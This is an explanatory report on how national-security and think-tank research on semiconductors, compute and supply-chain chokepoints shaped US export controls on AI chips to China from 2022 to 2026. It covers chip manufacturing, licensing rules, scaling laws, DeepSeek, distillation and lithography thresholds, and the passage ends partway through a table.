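# How national-security semiconductor research shaped US controls on AI chips

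## Advanced chips, export controls and the groups that studied them

On 7 October 2022, the United States cut China off from the best chips for artificial intelligence (AI) and from much of the machinery needed to make them. The new restrictions covered the whole country, whereas earlier limits on Chinese access to American technology had mostly targeted particular companies.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that administers the controls, explained their purpose when it announced them in *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). It wrote that China was using advanced chips and supercomputers to build weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, to make military decisions faster and more accurately, and to commit human rights abuses. BIS said less about how the rule originated,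 describing it as part of a review of its China policy that Under Secretary Alan Estevez had announced in Congress that July.

Almost three years before the US controls of October 2022, *Maintaining the AI Chip Competitive Advantage of the United States* (Khan, 2019) identified the machines that print circuit patterns as a key constraint on China's ability to make leading-edge chips. Saif Khan worked at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, and several people from CSET and similar bodies later joined the Biden administration. When an idea appears in a think-tank brief and later in a regulation, officials may have taken it from the brief or reached it on their own. Judging which happened requires some knowledge of how companies make chips and what a US export control can do.

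### From design to finished chip

A chip, or integrated circuit, is a set of electronic circuits on a small piece of semiconductor, usually silicon. Its working parts are transistors, tiny on-off switches, and a modern chip has billions of them. *The Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Khan, Mann and Peterson, 2021) divides production into design, fabrication, and a last stage of assembly, testing and packaging. A chip often goes through more than 1,000 steps and crosses international borders 70 or more times before it reaches a customer.

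Designers start by deciding what the chip has to do. They then draw up the logic of the circuits, turn it into a physical layout, and check that a chip built to that layout would work. Until the 1970s engineers drew the layout by hand. Chips now have billions of components, so engineers depend on specialised software, called electronic design automation, and often license ready-made parts of a design from other firms. Even so, designing a cutting-edge AI chip takes a year or longer, according to *How AI Chips Are Made*, an explainer from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank.

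Many chip design firms own no factory. Nvidia, which has an estimated 80 to 95 per cent of the market for AI chips, sends its finished designs to a foundry, a factory that makes chips for other companies. TSMC in Taiwan made the H100, Nvidia's most advanced chip of 2024. Intel, by contrast, has long made its own designs in its own plants. Any chip factory, whoever owns the designs, is called a fab. Fabs cost billions of dollars to build, and a single machine inside one can cost more than a hundred million.

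Inside the fab the raw material is a wafer, a thin disc sliced from a cylinder of very pure silicon. Machines build the circuits on it layer by layer:

1. A deposition tool adds a film of new material, and another tool coats the film with a light-sensitive chemical.
2. A lithography tool shines light through a patterned plate, which works like a stencil, and the light dissolves parts of the coating in the shape of the circuit.
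3. An etching tool carves that shape into the film underneath.
4. Other tools strip off the leftover coating, then clean and flatten the surface for the next layer.

A chip may contain dozens of layers, and one error can ruin it, so the fab uses inspection tools to check for faults throughout production. A packaging plant then cuts the wafer into chips, tests them, and encloses each in a protective case with external connections. The fab relies on outside companies for its chipmaking equipment, of which lithography tools are the most complex and expensive, and for its wafers, chemicals and gases.

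Engineers call each generation of this manufacturing technology a node and name it in nanometres (nm). A smaller number means a newer node, though the number is now more of a label than a measurement. Khan and colleagues explain that each new node roughly doubles the number of transistors that fit in a given area and makes the chips more cost-effective. The 7 nm node arrived in 2018 and the 5 nm node in 2020. When TSMC was already producing at 5 nm, China's most advanced chipmaker, SMIC, had reached 14 nm in small volumes.

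### Why AI takes chips by the thousand

To train an AI system, a computer processes huge amounts of data and adjusts the system's internal numbers a little at a time. Nearly all of this work consists of simple calculations that do not depend on one another. A general-purpose processor does them largely in sequence, whereas a graphics processing unit (GPU), first developed to draw images, does many at once. Over the 2010s, GPUs became the most widely used chips for training. CSET's *AI Chips* (April 2020) estimated that chips specialised for AI were tens or even thousands of times faster and more efficient at this work than general-purpose ones. CSET also estimated that relying on older AI chips, whose larger transistors use more electricity, would raise costs at least tenfold.

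Even the best chip is far too slow to train a large AI model alone. Developers mount chips in servers, computers built for data centres, and link them so that thousands work on the same training run. IAPS collected estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-3, released in 2020, on about 10,000 Nvidia chips and GPT-4, released in 2023, on 25,000 newer ones. The company later planned a facility with 400,000 chips that were newer still. IAPS also cites an analysis by the research group Epoch AI that attributes about 40 per cent of the growth in training compute (the computing power used to train AI) to larger numbers of chips, about 27 per cent to better chips and the remaining third to longer training runs.

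Chips that share a job must constantly exchange results, so a server-grade AI chip needs very fast connections to its neighbours as well as raw speed. A games console doesn't need those connections, and the drafters of the October 2022 rule made use of this difference. *Choking off China's Access to the Future of AI*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explained that the rule restricted only chips that were both very powerful and very fast at communicating, so China could still buy powerful chips meant for individual machines.

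### How a US export control works

Modern US export controls date from 1940, when Congress let the president restrict shipments of military equipment. *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* (Fergusson, Kerr and Casey, 2021) traces how these wartime powers became a Cold War instrument. In 1949 Congress passed a peacetime control law, and the United States and its European allies set up a committee to coordinate what they would withhold from the Soviet bloc. Chips are controlled as dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military applications. The Commerce Department licenses most of these goods under a 2018 act that has no expiry date.

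The basic tool of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) is the Commerce Control List, a catalogue of technologies defined by their technical characteristics. It largely follows a list that 42 countries maintain under the Wassenaar Arrangement, a voluntary agreement whose members include Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Russia. A company needs a licence from BIS to send a listed item to any country the control covers.

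Whether a licence requirement blocks sales depends on the policy officials follow when they review applications. Khan (2020), in *U.S. Semiconductor Exports to China*, found that officials considered applications for listed chip technologies case by case and had historically approved most of them. GPUs were not on the list for China. Under the strictest common policy, a presumption of denial, officials refuse applications unless there is a special reason to approve them. CSIS described a licence requirement with a presumption of denial as a new paperwork duty in law but a ban in practice.

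BIS can also restrict exports by recipient, using its Entity List of companies, institutes and people. According to BIS (2025), officials add a party when specific facts give them reasonable cause to believe that it has been involved in activities contrary to US national security or foreign policy, or poses a significant risk of becoming involved. Anyone sending a listed party goods covered by US export rules then needs a licence, often even for goods on no control list. BIS guidance describes the policy for reviewing licence applications as "most commonly, a presumption of denial". In 2020 the list had roughly 180 Chinese names, including the telecoms company Huawei.

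A listing can severely damage a company. In 2018 BIS listed Fujian Jinhua, a Chinese memory chip maker accused of stealing trade secrets from the American firm Micron. Fujian Jinhua had just built a $6 billion plant and was still installing its equipment. Khan writes that staff from the US supplier Applied Materials left on the day of the announcement, and that engineers from two other American suppliers and the Dutch lithography company ASML left soon after. Fujian Jinhua halted operations in 2019.

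An item control applies to all goods above a technical threshold that are exported to a given country, whoever the buyer is. End-use controls depend on what the goods are for, and end-user controls depend on who will have them. The Entity List and a rule against supplying a foreign army are both end-user controls.

The most advanced foundries are in Asia, so these controls would have limited effect on chips if they stopped at the American border. The foreign direct product rule extends them abroad. In a hypothetical case, a company in Shanghai designs a powerful AI chip and hires a foundry in Taiwan to make it. No American firm takes part, and the finished chips will go straight from Taiwan to Shanghai, but the foundry etches its wafers with a machine from California. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a chip of a controlled type comes under US jurisdiction if the plant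 that made it, or any equipment essential to making it, is the direct product of certain American technology or software. The etching machine meets that test. Because the foundry knows where the chips are going, it must apply to BIS for a licence, and it should expect a refusal because the application faces a presumption of denial.

Buying a Japanese etching machine would not exempt the foundry from the rule if the Japanese manufacturer had relied on the same American technology. Testing equipment also counts. However, the same fab could ship a simple washing-machine chip to Shanghai without a licence under this provision, because that type of chip is not controlled. A buyer on the Entity List may face a stricter version of the rule. According to CSIS, a Taiwanese company would obey the American regulation because a fab that defied it would risk losing access to the American equipment it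 runs on.

### The October 2022 rule

The rule added the most capable AI chips, and computers containing them, to the control list for China. It also extended the foreign direct product rule so that such chips made in foreign foundries needed a licence too. It added chipmaking equipment to the list and required a licence for items bound for any advanced fab in China, with a presumption of denial if the fab's owner was Chinese. American companies and individuals also needed a licence to help such fabs develop or produce chips.

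BIS has changed the details several times since. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) records that BIS tightened the controls in 2023, after Nvidia had designed chips for the Chinese market that fell just below the limits, and added controls on memory chips and equipment in 2024. In August 2025 the Trump administration instead approved sales to China of one AI chip each from Nvidia and AMD, on terms that gave the US government 15 per cent of the proceeds.

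### The groups that studied chips

CSET opened in January 2019 at Georgetown's Walsh School of Foreign Service, with money from a funder that also supported work on catastrophic risks from AI. It studies how emerging technologies affect security, and it aims to give policymakers nonpartisan analysis and to train future policymakers. Some of its staff moved into government. *National Power After AI* (Daniels and Chang, 2021), a CSET report that treats computing power as a new ingredient of national strength, includes a note that Matthew Daniels had taken a government post since writing it.

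Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) as a temporary commission. Its March 2021 final report warned that an adversary who overtook the United States in semiconductors "could gain the upper hand in every domain of warfare". People also moved from the commission into government office. In testimony to a House subcommittee, McGuire (2025) described working on technology protection and export controls at the NSCAI, the White House and the State Department.

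The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank that works on defence and national security, published a report on semiconductors by Chris Miller, who wrote the history *Chip War*, as part of a project on American industrial policy. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), also a Washington think tank, covers security and foreign affairs more broadly. It wrote that with the October 2022 rule, the United States had begun "strangling large segments of the Chinese technology industry".

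Catastrophic-risk researchers, who work in universities, non-profit organisations and AI companies, became interested in chips for a different reason. They study how advanced AI could cause civilisation-scale disasters, including by escaping human control. Training the most powerful systems requires a great many chips, so whoever controls the supply might be able to slow dangerous projects or attach safety conditions to them. These researchers call the use of computing power to steer AI "compute governance". A researcher with this aim and one who wants the United States to stay ahead of China can recommend the same control on the same machine, and their published reasons sometimes overlap. In its 2020 report on AI chips, CSET urged the United States and its allies to protect their advantage over China, and in the same passage promised to look for points of control that would make AI "broadly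 beneficial for all".

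## The AI triad and the case for controlling computing power

Researchers who wanted to keep ahead of China and those who wanted to prevent disasters both relied on the claim that computing power, or compute, largely determines how capable an AI system becomes. Ben Buchanan, who directed a project on AI and cybersecurity at CSET and later worked in the Biden White House, presented that claim to policymakers in 2020. *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security Strategy*, his paper, explained what goes into modern AI. In a magazine article the same summer, he argued that US policymakers were focusing on the wrong inputs to AI.

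### What goes into an AI system

Buchanan opened the paper with a definition: "Machine learning systems use computing power to execute algorithms that learn from data." He called data, algorithms and computing power the AI triad. He acknowledged that computer scientists had long divided the subject this way, and his contribution was to present the division to policymakers.

The definition covers machine learning, which replaced an older approach of programming human knowledge into the machine. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, drew heavily on knowledge that grandmasters had supplied. A machine learning system works out its own rules from examples, which are its data. The algorithm is the procedure for learning from them. In deep learning, the method Buchanan concentrated on, the procedure adjusts the system's internal numbers, called parameters,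 to fit the examples. Compute is the capacity to do this arithmetic.

His example was the text generator GPT-3. OpenAI's engineers collected almost a trillion words and filtered them down to about 540 gigabytes of human writing. They built an algorithm with around 175 billion parameters that learned to predict the next word in a passage, and ran it on high-performance computers for days.

Each part of the triad suggests different government policies, according to a student on an AI safety course who summarised *The AI Triad and What It Means for National Security* in a blog post. If algorithms are decisive, a country needs the few people who can design them, so immigration rules become part of AI strategy. If data are decisive, officials should look at what the state already holds, such as satellite images and medical records, and decide who may use them and how to check them for bias. The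 data must also suit the task, since a billion shopping records will not train a system to recognise military targets. If compute is decisive, a government can restrict exports of hardware to its rivals and help its own universities get access to it.

### The argument in Foreign Affairs

The triad does not by itself rank the three inputs. Buchanan came close to ranking them in *The U.S. Has AI Competition All Wrong*, which Foreign Affairs published in the summer of 2020. His argument has four premises:

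1. More compute makes AI systems more capable.
2. Policymakers have concentrated on data and algorithms, and China does well in both.
3. Compute comes from physical goods, which governments can withhold.
4. The United States and its allies control the supply of those goods.

He concluded that they could slow China's AI development by restricting sales of chips or of the machines that make them.

To show the importance of compute, he cited OpenAI's estimate that the amount used to train top AI systems had grown 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018. A machine doing 3,640 quadrillion calculations a second would need a day to complete GPT-3's training, and an ordinary laptop would need several thousand years.

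By contrast, people in technology marketing and presidential primaries compared data to oil. Buchanan wrote that China's bureaucracy gathered data on a massive scale and that its companies had made notable progress in algorithms, though he warned against overstating either strength. Compute got little attention because people treated it as "a boring commodity".

The strategy depends on a premise that Buchanan left mostly unstated, that physical goods are easier to control than information. Nobody can take back a published algorithm. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence* pointed out that private companies already give away the general-purpose software libraries that AI developers use. It called new controls on such software, on untrained algorithms and on most datasets unnecessary and probably counterproductive. Chips are different because smugglers can move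 them but can't copy them, so a buyer needs the physical chips or access to a data centre that has them.

Buchanan thought export controls might have diminishing returns, because Chinese chip companies could grow faster without Western competition. He considered restrictions on chipmaking equipment more promising, since China was less likely to develop it alone, but thought time was running out to impose them. He also wanted the United States to spend more on its own chip industry and to give academic researchers access to compute, because few if any of them could have afforded to train GPT-3.

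### What scaling laws and GPT-3 added

OpenAI's growth figures showed that developers were using far more compute during years when AI improved, but not how much of the improvement came from the compute. The computer scientist Rich Sutton had offered one answer in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019), an essay that influenced Buchanan's paper. He argued from 70 years of AI research that general methods able to exploit more computation had proved the most effective "by a large margin". A sceptic could interpret that history differently.

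In January 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. They trained language models of many sizes and recorded each model's loss, a number that is higher the worse the model predicts the next word. Loss fell along a smooth curve as compute increased. If developers divided extra compute sensibly between a larger model and more training text, loss was roughly proportional to compute raised to the power −0.05. Each tenfold increase in compute therefore cut the loss by about 11 per cent. These gains were small and came at rapidly rising cost, but their regularity made them valuable. Some of the trends held across more than seven powers of ten, so a developer could estimate what a bigger training run would achieve before paying for it.

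The curves did not show whether predicting text slightly better would make a system more useful. GPT-3, which OpenAI described that May, was some evidence that it would. OpenAI had trained it only to predict words, yet it could correct grammar, translate, unscramble anagrams and answer trivia questions. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy recalled that in about 2011 he would hardly have known how to use a computer ten times bigger (quoted in Willison, 2024). He wrote that the GPT-3 paper described something that would get better at many practical tasks "if you only trained a bigger one".

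Buchanan later said that these two results had convinced him and others about to join the Biden administration that compute mattered. In an interview recorded in late 2025, ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, he called the scaling-laws paper probably the strongest technical signal of the period, because it "put real math behind the intuition" that a few people already had. He saw GPT-3 as further evidence that large investments would bring returns. He also admitted that in 2021 he could not prove to anyone that compute mattered.

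This is a former official's account of a policy he is proud of, and by then he was advising Anthropic, the AI company that members of the scaling-laws team had founded. His 2020 article partly confirms the account. It shows that he was already arguing for compute that summer, with GPT-3 as a main example, although it doesn't mention the scaling-laws paper. His recollection alone is weaker evidence of what persuaded the others.

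### Could the growth continue?

Researchers at CSET raised doubts about the importance of compute before the October 2022 rule. In January of that year, Lohn and Musser (2022) asked in *AI and Compute* what would happen if the trend Buchanan had cited continued. The compute used for the largest training runs had been doubling every 3.4 months.

They estimated that training GPT-3 would have cost about $1.65 million at Google's advertised cloud prices with chips running at full speed, though they thought $4.6 million was more realistic. A model on the trend line at the end of 2021 would have cost over $450 million. On this trend, the cost of a model would have passed that of the $13 billion search for the Higgs boson by May 2023 and exceeded the economic output of the United States by June 2026. Even a doubling every two years in the compute available for a dollar would delay that last date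 by less than a year.

Chips would also run short. Lohn and Musser estimated that about 35 million AI processors reached data centres each year. If the trend continued, by the end of 2025 a single model would need every such processor in the world for three years. The engineering was also getting harder, because the largest models no longer fitted on one chip. Each copy of Megatron-Turing, a model that Nvidia and Microsoft announced in 2021, occupied 280 GPUs. Lohn and Musser thought that data congestion between so many chips was arguably the main obstacle to further growth.

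They concluded that progress would depend more on better algorithms and on applications for particular tasks. AlphaFold, which transformed how scientists predict protein structures, had needed only 16 of Google's AI chips for a few weeks. They advised the government to focus on training and attracting talented researchers "rather than simply outspending rivals on computing power".

Lohn and Musser were right that the 3.4-month doubling pace could not last. Epoch AI's *Projecting compute trends* put the doubling time since the start of the deep learning era at about six months, or roughly fourfold growth a year instead of more than elevenfold. Epoch AI agreed that even growth well above the pace of Moore's law, the tendency of chips to double in power every two years, could not last for many years. The engineering obstacle turned out to be smaller than Lohn and Musser feared. Megatron-Turing's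 developers used 4,480 GPUs in total, whereas OpenAI trained GPT-4 on an estimated 25,000.

The chip shortage did arrive, but it strengthens the case for controls. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can’t Get Enough Chips* (2026) reported that demand for compute was still growing exponentially and that chip production was now limiting new AI computing capacity. CNAS argued that this scarcity gave the United States more leverage. Buchanan's case required only that a developer with much more compute than its rival could build better systems, even if compute stopped doubling every few months. Lohn and Musser themselves found that growth in compute had generally contributed more to the best systems than improved algorithms had.

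### Talent as a missing input

Buchanan's triad has no separate category for people and includes them through algorithms, which somebody has to invent. In a May 2023 talk at CSET, Micah Musser argued that this understates their role because data and chips also depend on talent, since people label datasets and design processors.

A CSET survey of more than 400 AI researchers supported Musser. The researchers said a lack of talent held back their work more often than a lack of compute. Over half said they would use a doubled budget to hire researchers or engineers, while only about a fifth would buy more compute. Most strongly agreed that compute had driven the previous decade of progress, but for the next decade, fewer strongly agreed about compute than about any other factor listed. CSET's *How Important Is Compute to the Future of AI*, which announced the talk, warned that compute "isn’t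 the all-purpose lever that many policymakers wish it were".

The survey is good evidence about typical AI researchers but weaker evidence about the companies that build the largest models. It is least informative about the most powerful general systems, which American officials especially cared about. Respondents who used more compute worried more about getting enough of it, and Musser noted that language models accounted for most of the extreme growth in compute, while most researchers worked on something else.

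Talent is also difficult to withhold. In a 2026 Hoover Institution study, Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of 356 researchers behind the main papers of DeepSeek, a leading Chinese AI company. Of the 271 whose affiliations they could establish, 145 had worked only at Chinese institutions. The United States could try to keep more of the researchers it trains, but its export controls don't reach people who never left China. The American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips* argues for restricting compute because China has advantages in people, data and manufacturing capacity, and compute is one of the few inputs in which it remains behind.

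Some analysts now expect data to regain importance. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Data Crunch* suggested that chips might become less scarce over the next five years and that the United States should use trade deals to secure valuable datasets. The chip shortage that CNAS described in 2026 is evidence against that forecast. The proposal also aims to give American developers more data rather than to deny data to China.

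### DeepSeek and the falling cost of a given ability

In early 2025 DeepSeek released a model that competed with the best Western systems and reportedly cost only about $6 million to train. If Chinese engineers could make up for scarce chips with better algorithms, withholding chips would achieve little.

The price was based on about 2.8 million hours of chip time at an assumed $2 an hour, according to DeepSeek's technical report on the underlying model. It covered training the final model but not the earlier research and experiments. The chips were 2,048 Nvidia H800s, a version made for China that Nvidia could legally sell there until the 2023 tightening. DeepSeek therefore still relied on good American chips, though it used them unusually well.

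Efficiency gains also predate DeepSeek. Lohn and Musser noted that by 2018 developers could match a landmark 2012 image recognition system with one twenty-fifth of the computation. Over the same six years, the compute used in the largest training runs grew 300,000-fold, because developers used the savings to build more ambitious systems. An American company that learns DeepSeek's methods can apply them with far more chips. Compute also limits how many experiments a company can run to find further efficiency gains and how many customers it can serve.

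Even so, DeepSeek exposed a limit to what controls can do. In 2024 a CNAS report on trends in AI had already found that better algorithms and hardware quickly reduce the cost of matching the recent state of the art, so abilities spread even if only a few companies can afford to lead. A country with less compute may therefore fall behind but still reach any given level of ability soon after the leader. Buchanan accepted something close to this in his ChinaTalk interview. He said the best defence of building a lead in compute was that "it buys us time", and he would give the United States no credit for time it failed to use. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) was more pessimistic, arguing that export controls alone would largely fail to slow Chinese AI, partly because of smuggling and gaps in enforcement.

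### Distillation

A Chinese developer can also benefit from American chips without having any. In distillation, a developer sends many questions to a stronger model, collects the answers and trains its own model to give similar ones. The stronger model's owner has already paid for the compute that made those answers possible. The technique is common and not in itself illegal, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers from using it to build competing products.

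Even when chips stay in American data centres, some of what they produce leaves over the internet as text, which complicates the idea that governments can withhold compute. The House Select Committee on the CCP, which focuses on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, alleged that DeepSeek and other Chinese companies had extracted abilities from American models and had also trained on restricted Nvidia chips. It concluded that China could not sustain a competitive AI industry without Western equipment, chips and stolen model capabilities. The committee favours stricter controls, which this conclusion supports.

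On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation, The Next Web reported in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Reuters reported in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026) that Chinese officials had defended distillation as a standard technique when the two governments discussed it in July. In the same article, an unnamed American official said Washington regarded distillation as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several.

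If the American official is right, DeepSeek's efficiency is a weaker argument against Buchanan, because part of the saving came from compute that American companies had paid for. But chip controls would still be incomplete without protection for the models. If the Chinese developers' success came more from their own engineering, protecting American models would recover less of the American lead.

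### Where Chinese models stand

As of December 2026, the strongest publicly available models are American, and the best Chinese models are some months behind. Chinese companies lead in open models, which anyone can download and run. Four years after *AI and Compute*, Lohn (2026) told a congressional commission that American companies had lost their lead in open models and that cheap Chinese models were undercutting American AI services. Large American companies use the Chinese models partly because they can keep sensitive data on their own servers. A report by two Republican House committee chairs named Airbnb and DoorDash among the users (covered in The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*, 2026). Lohn also warned Americans against assuming that China shares their fixation on having the most advanced model.

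Supporters of controls can point to the remaining gap. Feith, writing for the Hudson Institute, called compute China's "principal chokepoint in the AI race" because China has less of it, and of lower quality, than the United States and its allies. That fits Buchanan's prediction that a shortage of compute would slow China. But a gap of some months is a modest effect for controls in force for four years, and chips may not explain all of it, since American companies already led when the controls began. Nobody can observe how far Chinese companies would have got with an unrestricted supply of chips.

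## Chokepoints in the chip supply chain

Buchanan's strategy could work only if the United States and its allies controlled the supply of advanced chips. No single country controls that supply because companies in many countries share the work, so a government that wants to withhold chips has to find the inputs that the buyer can't get elsewhere. Khan and his colleagues at CSET called these inputs chokepoints. A fab needs them to make advanced chips, and only companies in the United States and allied countries produce them.

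### Four marks of a chokepoint

Some chokepoints last longer than others. Khan (2021), in *Securing Semiconductor Supply Chains*, gave four marks of a robust one:

1. It is a physical thing that is difficult to steal or copy.
2. It is expensive.
3. Making it takes tacit know-how, the kind that engineers acquire by practice and can't fully write down.
4. Few firms supply it, especially because high start-up costs or economies of scale keep others out.

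A large market share gives a country little leverage if its rivals can easily make the product themselves. Khan and colleagues found that American industry was the only source of wafer marking systems, which use a laser to label wafers. The world market for them was worth about $500,000 in 2019, and the technology was simple enough for China to develop readily. Japan's 88 per cent share of the market for wafer handlers, which move and store wafers, also gives it little leverage. Lin points out in *Beyond TSMC and EUV* that these machines are relatively simple and that firms in China and several other countries already make them.

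Chip design software is harder to control because it is easy to copy. American firms had 96 per cent of the market, and nobody else sold tools that could design a leading-edge chip from start to finish. Chinese design software companies employed about 300 engineers in total, while the American firm Synopsys alone had more than 5,000. But Khan warned that Chinese chip designers could pirate the software, and that a ban might not affect programs already installed on customers' own computers. He treated a ban on sales to chip designers as a backup option.

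Khan saw a better opportunity in the software's connection to the fab. Each fab describes its manufacturing process in a file called a process design kit, which software companies use to adapt their tools to that fab. If American companies stopped adapting their tools to advanced Chinese fabs, nobody could design chips for those fabs to make. An old pirated copy of the software wouldn't help, because it would contain no model of the new process. But export controls cover information that leaves the United States, and here the information may travel only from the Chinese fab to the American company, so Khan thought the government might need other laws to stop American companies from doing this work.

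Chinese commentators had identified many of the same weaknesses before CSET opened. According to Defense One's *China's chip chokepoints*, the Chinese government's *S&T Daily* listed 35 "chokepoint" technologies in 2018. Eight of them concerned the design and manufacture of advanced chips.

### How CSET mapped the chain

Khan and colleagues divided the industry into seven sectors and then into dozens of products, from silicon wafers to test equipment. They collected market data for 2019, assigned each company's sales to the country of its headquarters, and rated how well Chinese firms could make each product. They also estimated how much value each part of the chain adds to a chip. On this measure, the United States contributed 39 per cent, its allies in Asia and Europe another 53 per cent, and China 6 per cent.

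Those totals are a poor guide to leverage. Design software accounts for only 1.5 per cent of the value of chips, so the American near-monopoly on it adds less than 1.5 percentage points to the US total of 39 per cent. The record of who made each product was more useful. Khan used it to work out the smallest group of countries that could cut China off, and whether they already restricted sales. Four of his chokepoints appear below. Extreme ultraviolet (EUV) and immersion machines are the two most advanced types of lithography tool, and photoresist is the light-sensitive chemical that coats the wafer.

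| Input | Main suppliers | Smallest group able to control it | Controlled for China in January 2021? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUV lithography machines | ASML (Netherlands) only | Netherlands | Yes |
| Immersion lithography machines | ASML and Nikon (Japan) | Netherlands and Japan | No |
| Chip design software | American firms (96 per cent) | United States | No |
| Photoresists for both types of machine | Japanese, American and South Korean firms | Japan, United States and South Korea | Only those for EUV |

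Photoresist differs from the rest because a fab uses it up. Khan compared it to ink cartridges for a printer. A ban on photoresist could therefore stop existing fabs much sooner than a ban on new machines, which leaves them running, perhaps for years. In July 2019, Japan restricted exports of photoresists and two other chemicals to South Korea. Khan wrote that this put Samsung's fabs in jeopardy.

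Sorting companies by headquarters hides a weakness in the American position, because American companies also manufacture abroad. In *Preserving the Chokepoints* (May 2022), CSET reported that Applied Materials, one of the three largest American toolmakers, did half its manufacturing in Singapore. Ordinary US export controls typically don't stop an American company from shipping machines to China from a plant abroad. The foreign direct product rule can, but it also gives companies a reason to design products without American technology.

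CSET therefore advised against unilateral equipment controls and called for a new agreement among the United States, Japan and a few other allies. The danger was still mostly in the future, because plants in the United States, Japan and the Netherlands produced most of the world's equipment exports, and American firms had gone abroad largely for older reasons, such as being close to customers in East Asia.

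### Weaponized interdependence, and China's own chokepoints

The political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman had described this kind of power in a 2019 article, *Weaponized Interdependence*. They argued that global networks tend to concentrate around a few hubs, and that a state with legal authority over a hub can watch what passes through it or shut an opponent out. They called shutting an opponent out the chokepoint effect. One of their main examples was SWIFT, the Belgian-based messaging system that banks use for international payments. SWIFT cut off Iranian banks in 2012 under American and European pressure.

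Chip production fits the theory, except that the most important hub isn't American. ASML answers to the Dutch government, which in 2019 declined to renew its licence to ship an EUV machine to China after the United States had pressed it to block the sale. Washington does have an indirect hold. ASML's machines use light sources from its American subsidiary Cymer, as well as German mirrors and lasers. Khan noted that the United States or Germany could use these parts to restrict re-exports of the machines even if the Dutch did not take part. Farrell and Newman explain why a hub gives a state power, while Khan's four marks help to predict how long the power will last. (Khan also cites a related paper by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe on what makes an asset strategic.)

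China also dominates the supply of some chip materials. In 2019 it produced 95.7 per cent of the world's primary gallium, a metal used in some specialised chips, and it supplied 80 per cent of American imports of rare earths, a group of metals with uses in chipmaking. Khan thought the risk from gallium was only moderate. Nearly all chips use silicon wafers, though gallium compounds matter for defence and space equipment. Producers outside China were probably holding back output because of a surplus, and the world could produce several times as much gallium as it did. The know-how and capital needed to produce it were only small barriers to China's competitors.

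Rare earths are a stronger case. China briefly curbed exports in 2010, and by 2018 its share of mining had fallen from 97 to 71 per cent, so using the chokepoint seems to have weakened it. But China still processed virtually all mined rare earths, including those from the Mountain Pass mine in California.

When Khan wrote in January 2021, China had not substantially restricted exports in response to American chip controls. He advised keeping the controls narrow, partly to reduce the risk of such restrictions. China began requiring licences for gallium exports in August 2023, ten months after the October 2022 rule. Silverado Policy Accelerator, a Washington research organisation, reported that China was still restricting rare-earth exports to the United States in April 2026. The retaliation Khan treated as a possibility has happened, though his estimate of how easily buyers could replace Chinese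 gallium may still be right.

### Why lithography comes first

Lithography machines that use shorter wavelengths of light can draw finer lines. Khan and colleagues matched each type of machine to the most advanced node it could support:

- i-line machines use light with a wavelength of 365 nm and reach the 350 nm node.
- Krypton fluoride machines use 248 nm light and reach 150 nm.
- Dry argon fluoride machines use 193 nm light and reach 65 nm.
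- Immersion machines use the same 193 nm light but send it through a layer of very pure water, which focuses it further. They reach 7 nm.
- EUV machines use 13.5 nm light, and mass production at 5 nm requires them.

Krypton fluoride, dry argon fluoride and immersion machines all use deep ultraviolet (DUV) lithography. Immersion machines reach small nodes through multipatterning, in which the fab divides a dense pattern into several looser ones and prints them one after another on the same layer. This takes longer and creates more chances for error. TSMC first made 7 nm chips with immersion machines and later used EUV as well for an improved version.

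EUV machines have all four marks of a robust chokepoint. Each contains about 100,000 parts and 2 kilometres of hosing. Khan and Carrick Flynn estimated in a 2020 paper for Brookings, a Washington think tank, that equipping one fab with them costs more than a billion dollars. The machines also require so much know-how that, by Khan's account, ASML needed another decade after selling its first one in 2010 to make the technology viable for mass production.

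Export controls on lithography machines also affect demand for other chipmaking tools. An etching tool that can carve 7 nm features is of little use to a fab that can't print them. Khan expected that Chinese fabs without the right lithography machines would not buy the other equipment for the same production line, so American toolmakers would lose those sales even if the US didn't restrict their tools.

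Lithography controls are also simpler to administer. Each type of lithography machine is used for a particular range of nodes, whereas some etching and deposition tools can serve both old and new fabs. For those tools, officials would have to decide based on which fab was buying. Khan thought a permitted fab was unlikely to pass equipment to a forbidden one, because the machines are room-sized and fragile, and suppliers usually help install them. He said there was no record of such diversion in China.

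The Soviet record is less reassuring. The CIA estimated in 1986 that the Soviet Union had acquired more than 3,000 pieces of Western chipmaking equipment since the early 1970s, enough for 24 fabs. According to Defense One, American authorities in 2024 charged a buyer in Chicago with trying to send a machine from California to a sanctioned Chinese company without declaring its destination. The machine cuts finished wafers into chips and is far simpler than a lithography tool, so the case doesn't refute Khan's point about the largest machines.

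If controls covered only lithography, China could concentrate its subsidies there and, if it succeeded, import everything else. Khan saw controls on all the chokepoint equipment as insurance, because China would then have to master many technologies at once. Broader controls would also help diplomatically. The United States makes no EUV or immersion machines, so under a lithography-only policy it would be asking the Dutch and Japanese to restrict their own companies while American firms faced no new ban. Khan argued that controlling American tools as well would give Washington some "skin in the game".

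### Where to set the threshold

Governments also have to decide how advanced a fab must be before the controls apply. Khan compared four thresholds, each covering equipment for a given node and every newer one.

| Threshold | Lithography or other tools involved | Cost of chips China could still make, relative to 5 nm chips | China's projected equipment spending within the threshold, 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
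| 45 nm | Mostly immersion lithography | 25 times | $9.6 billion |
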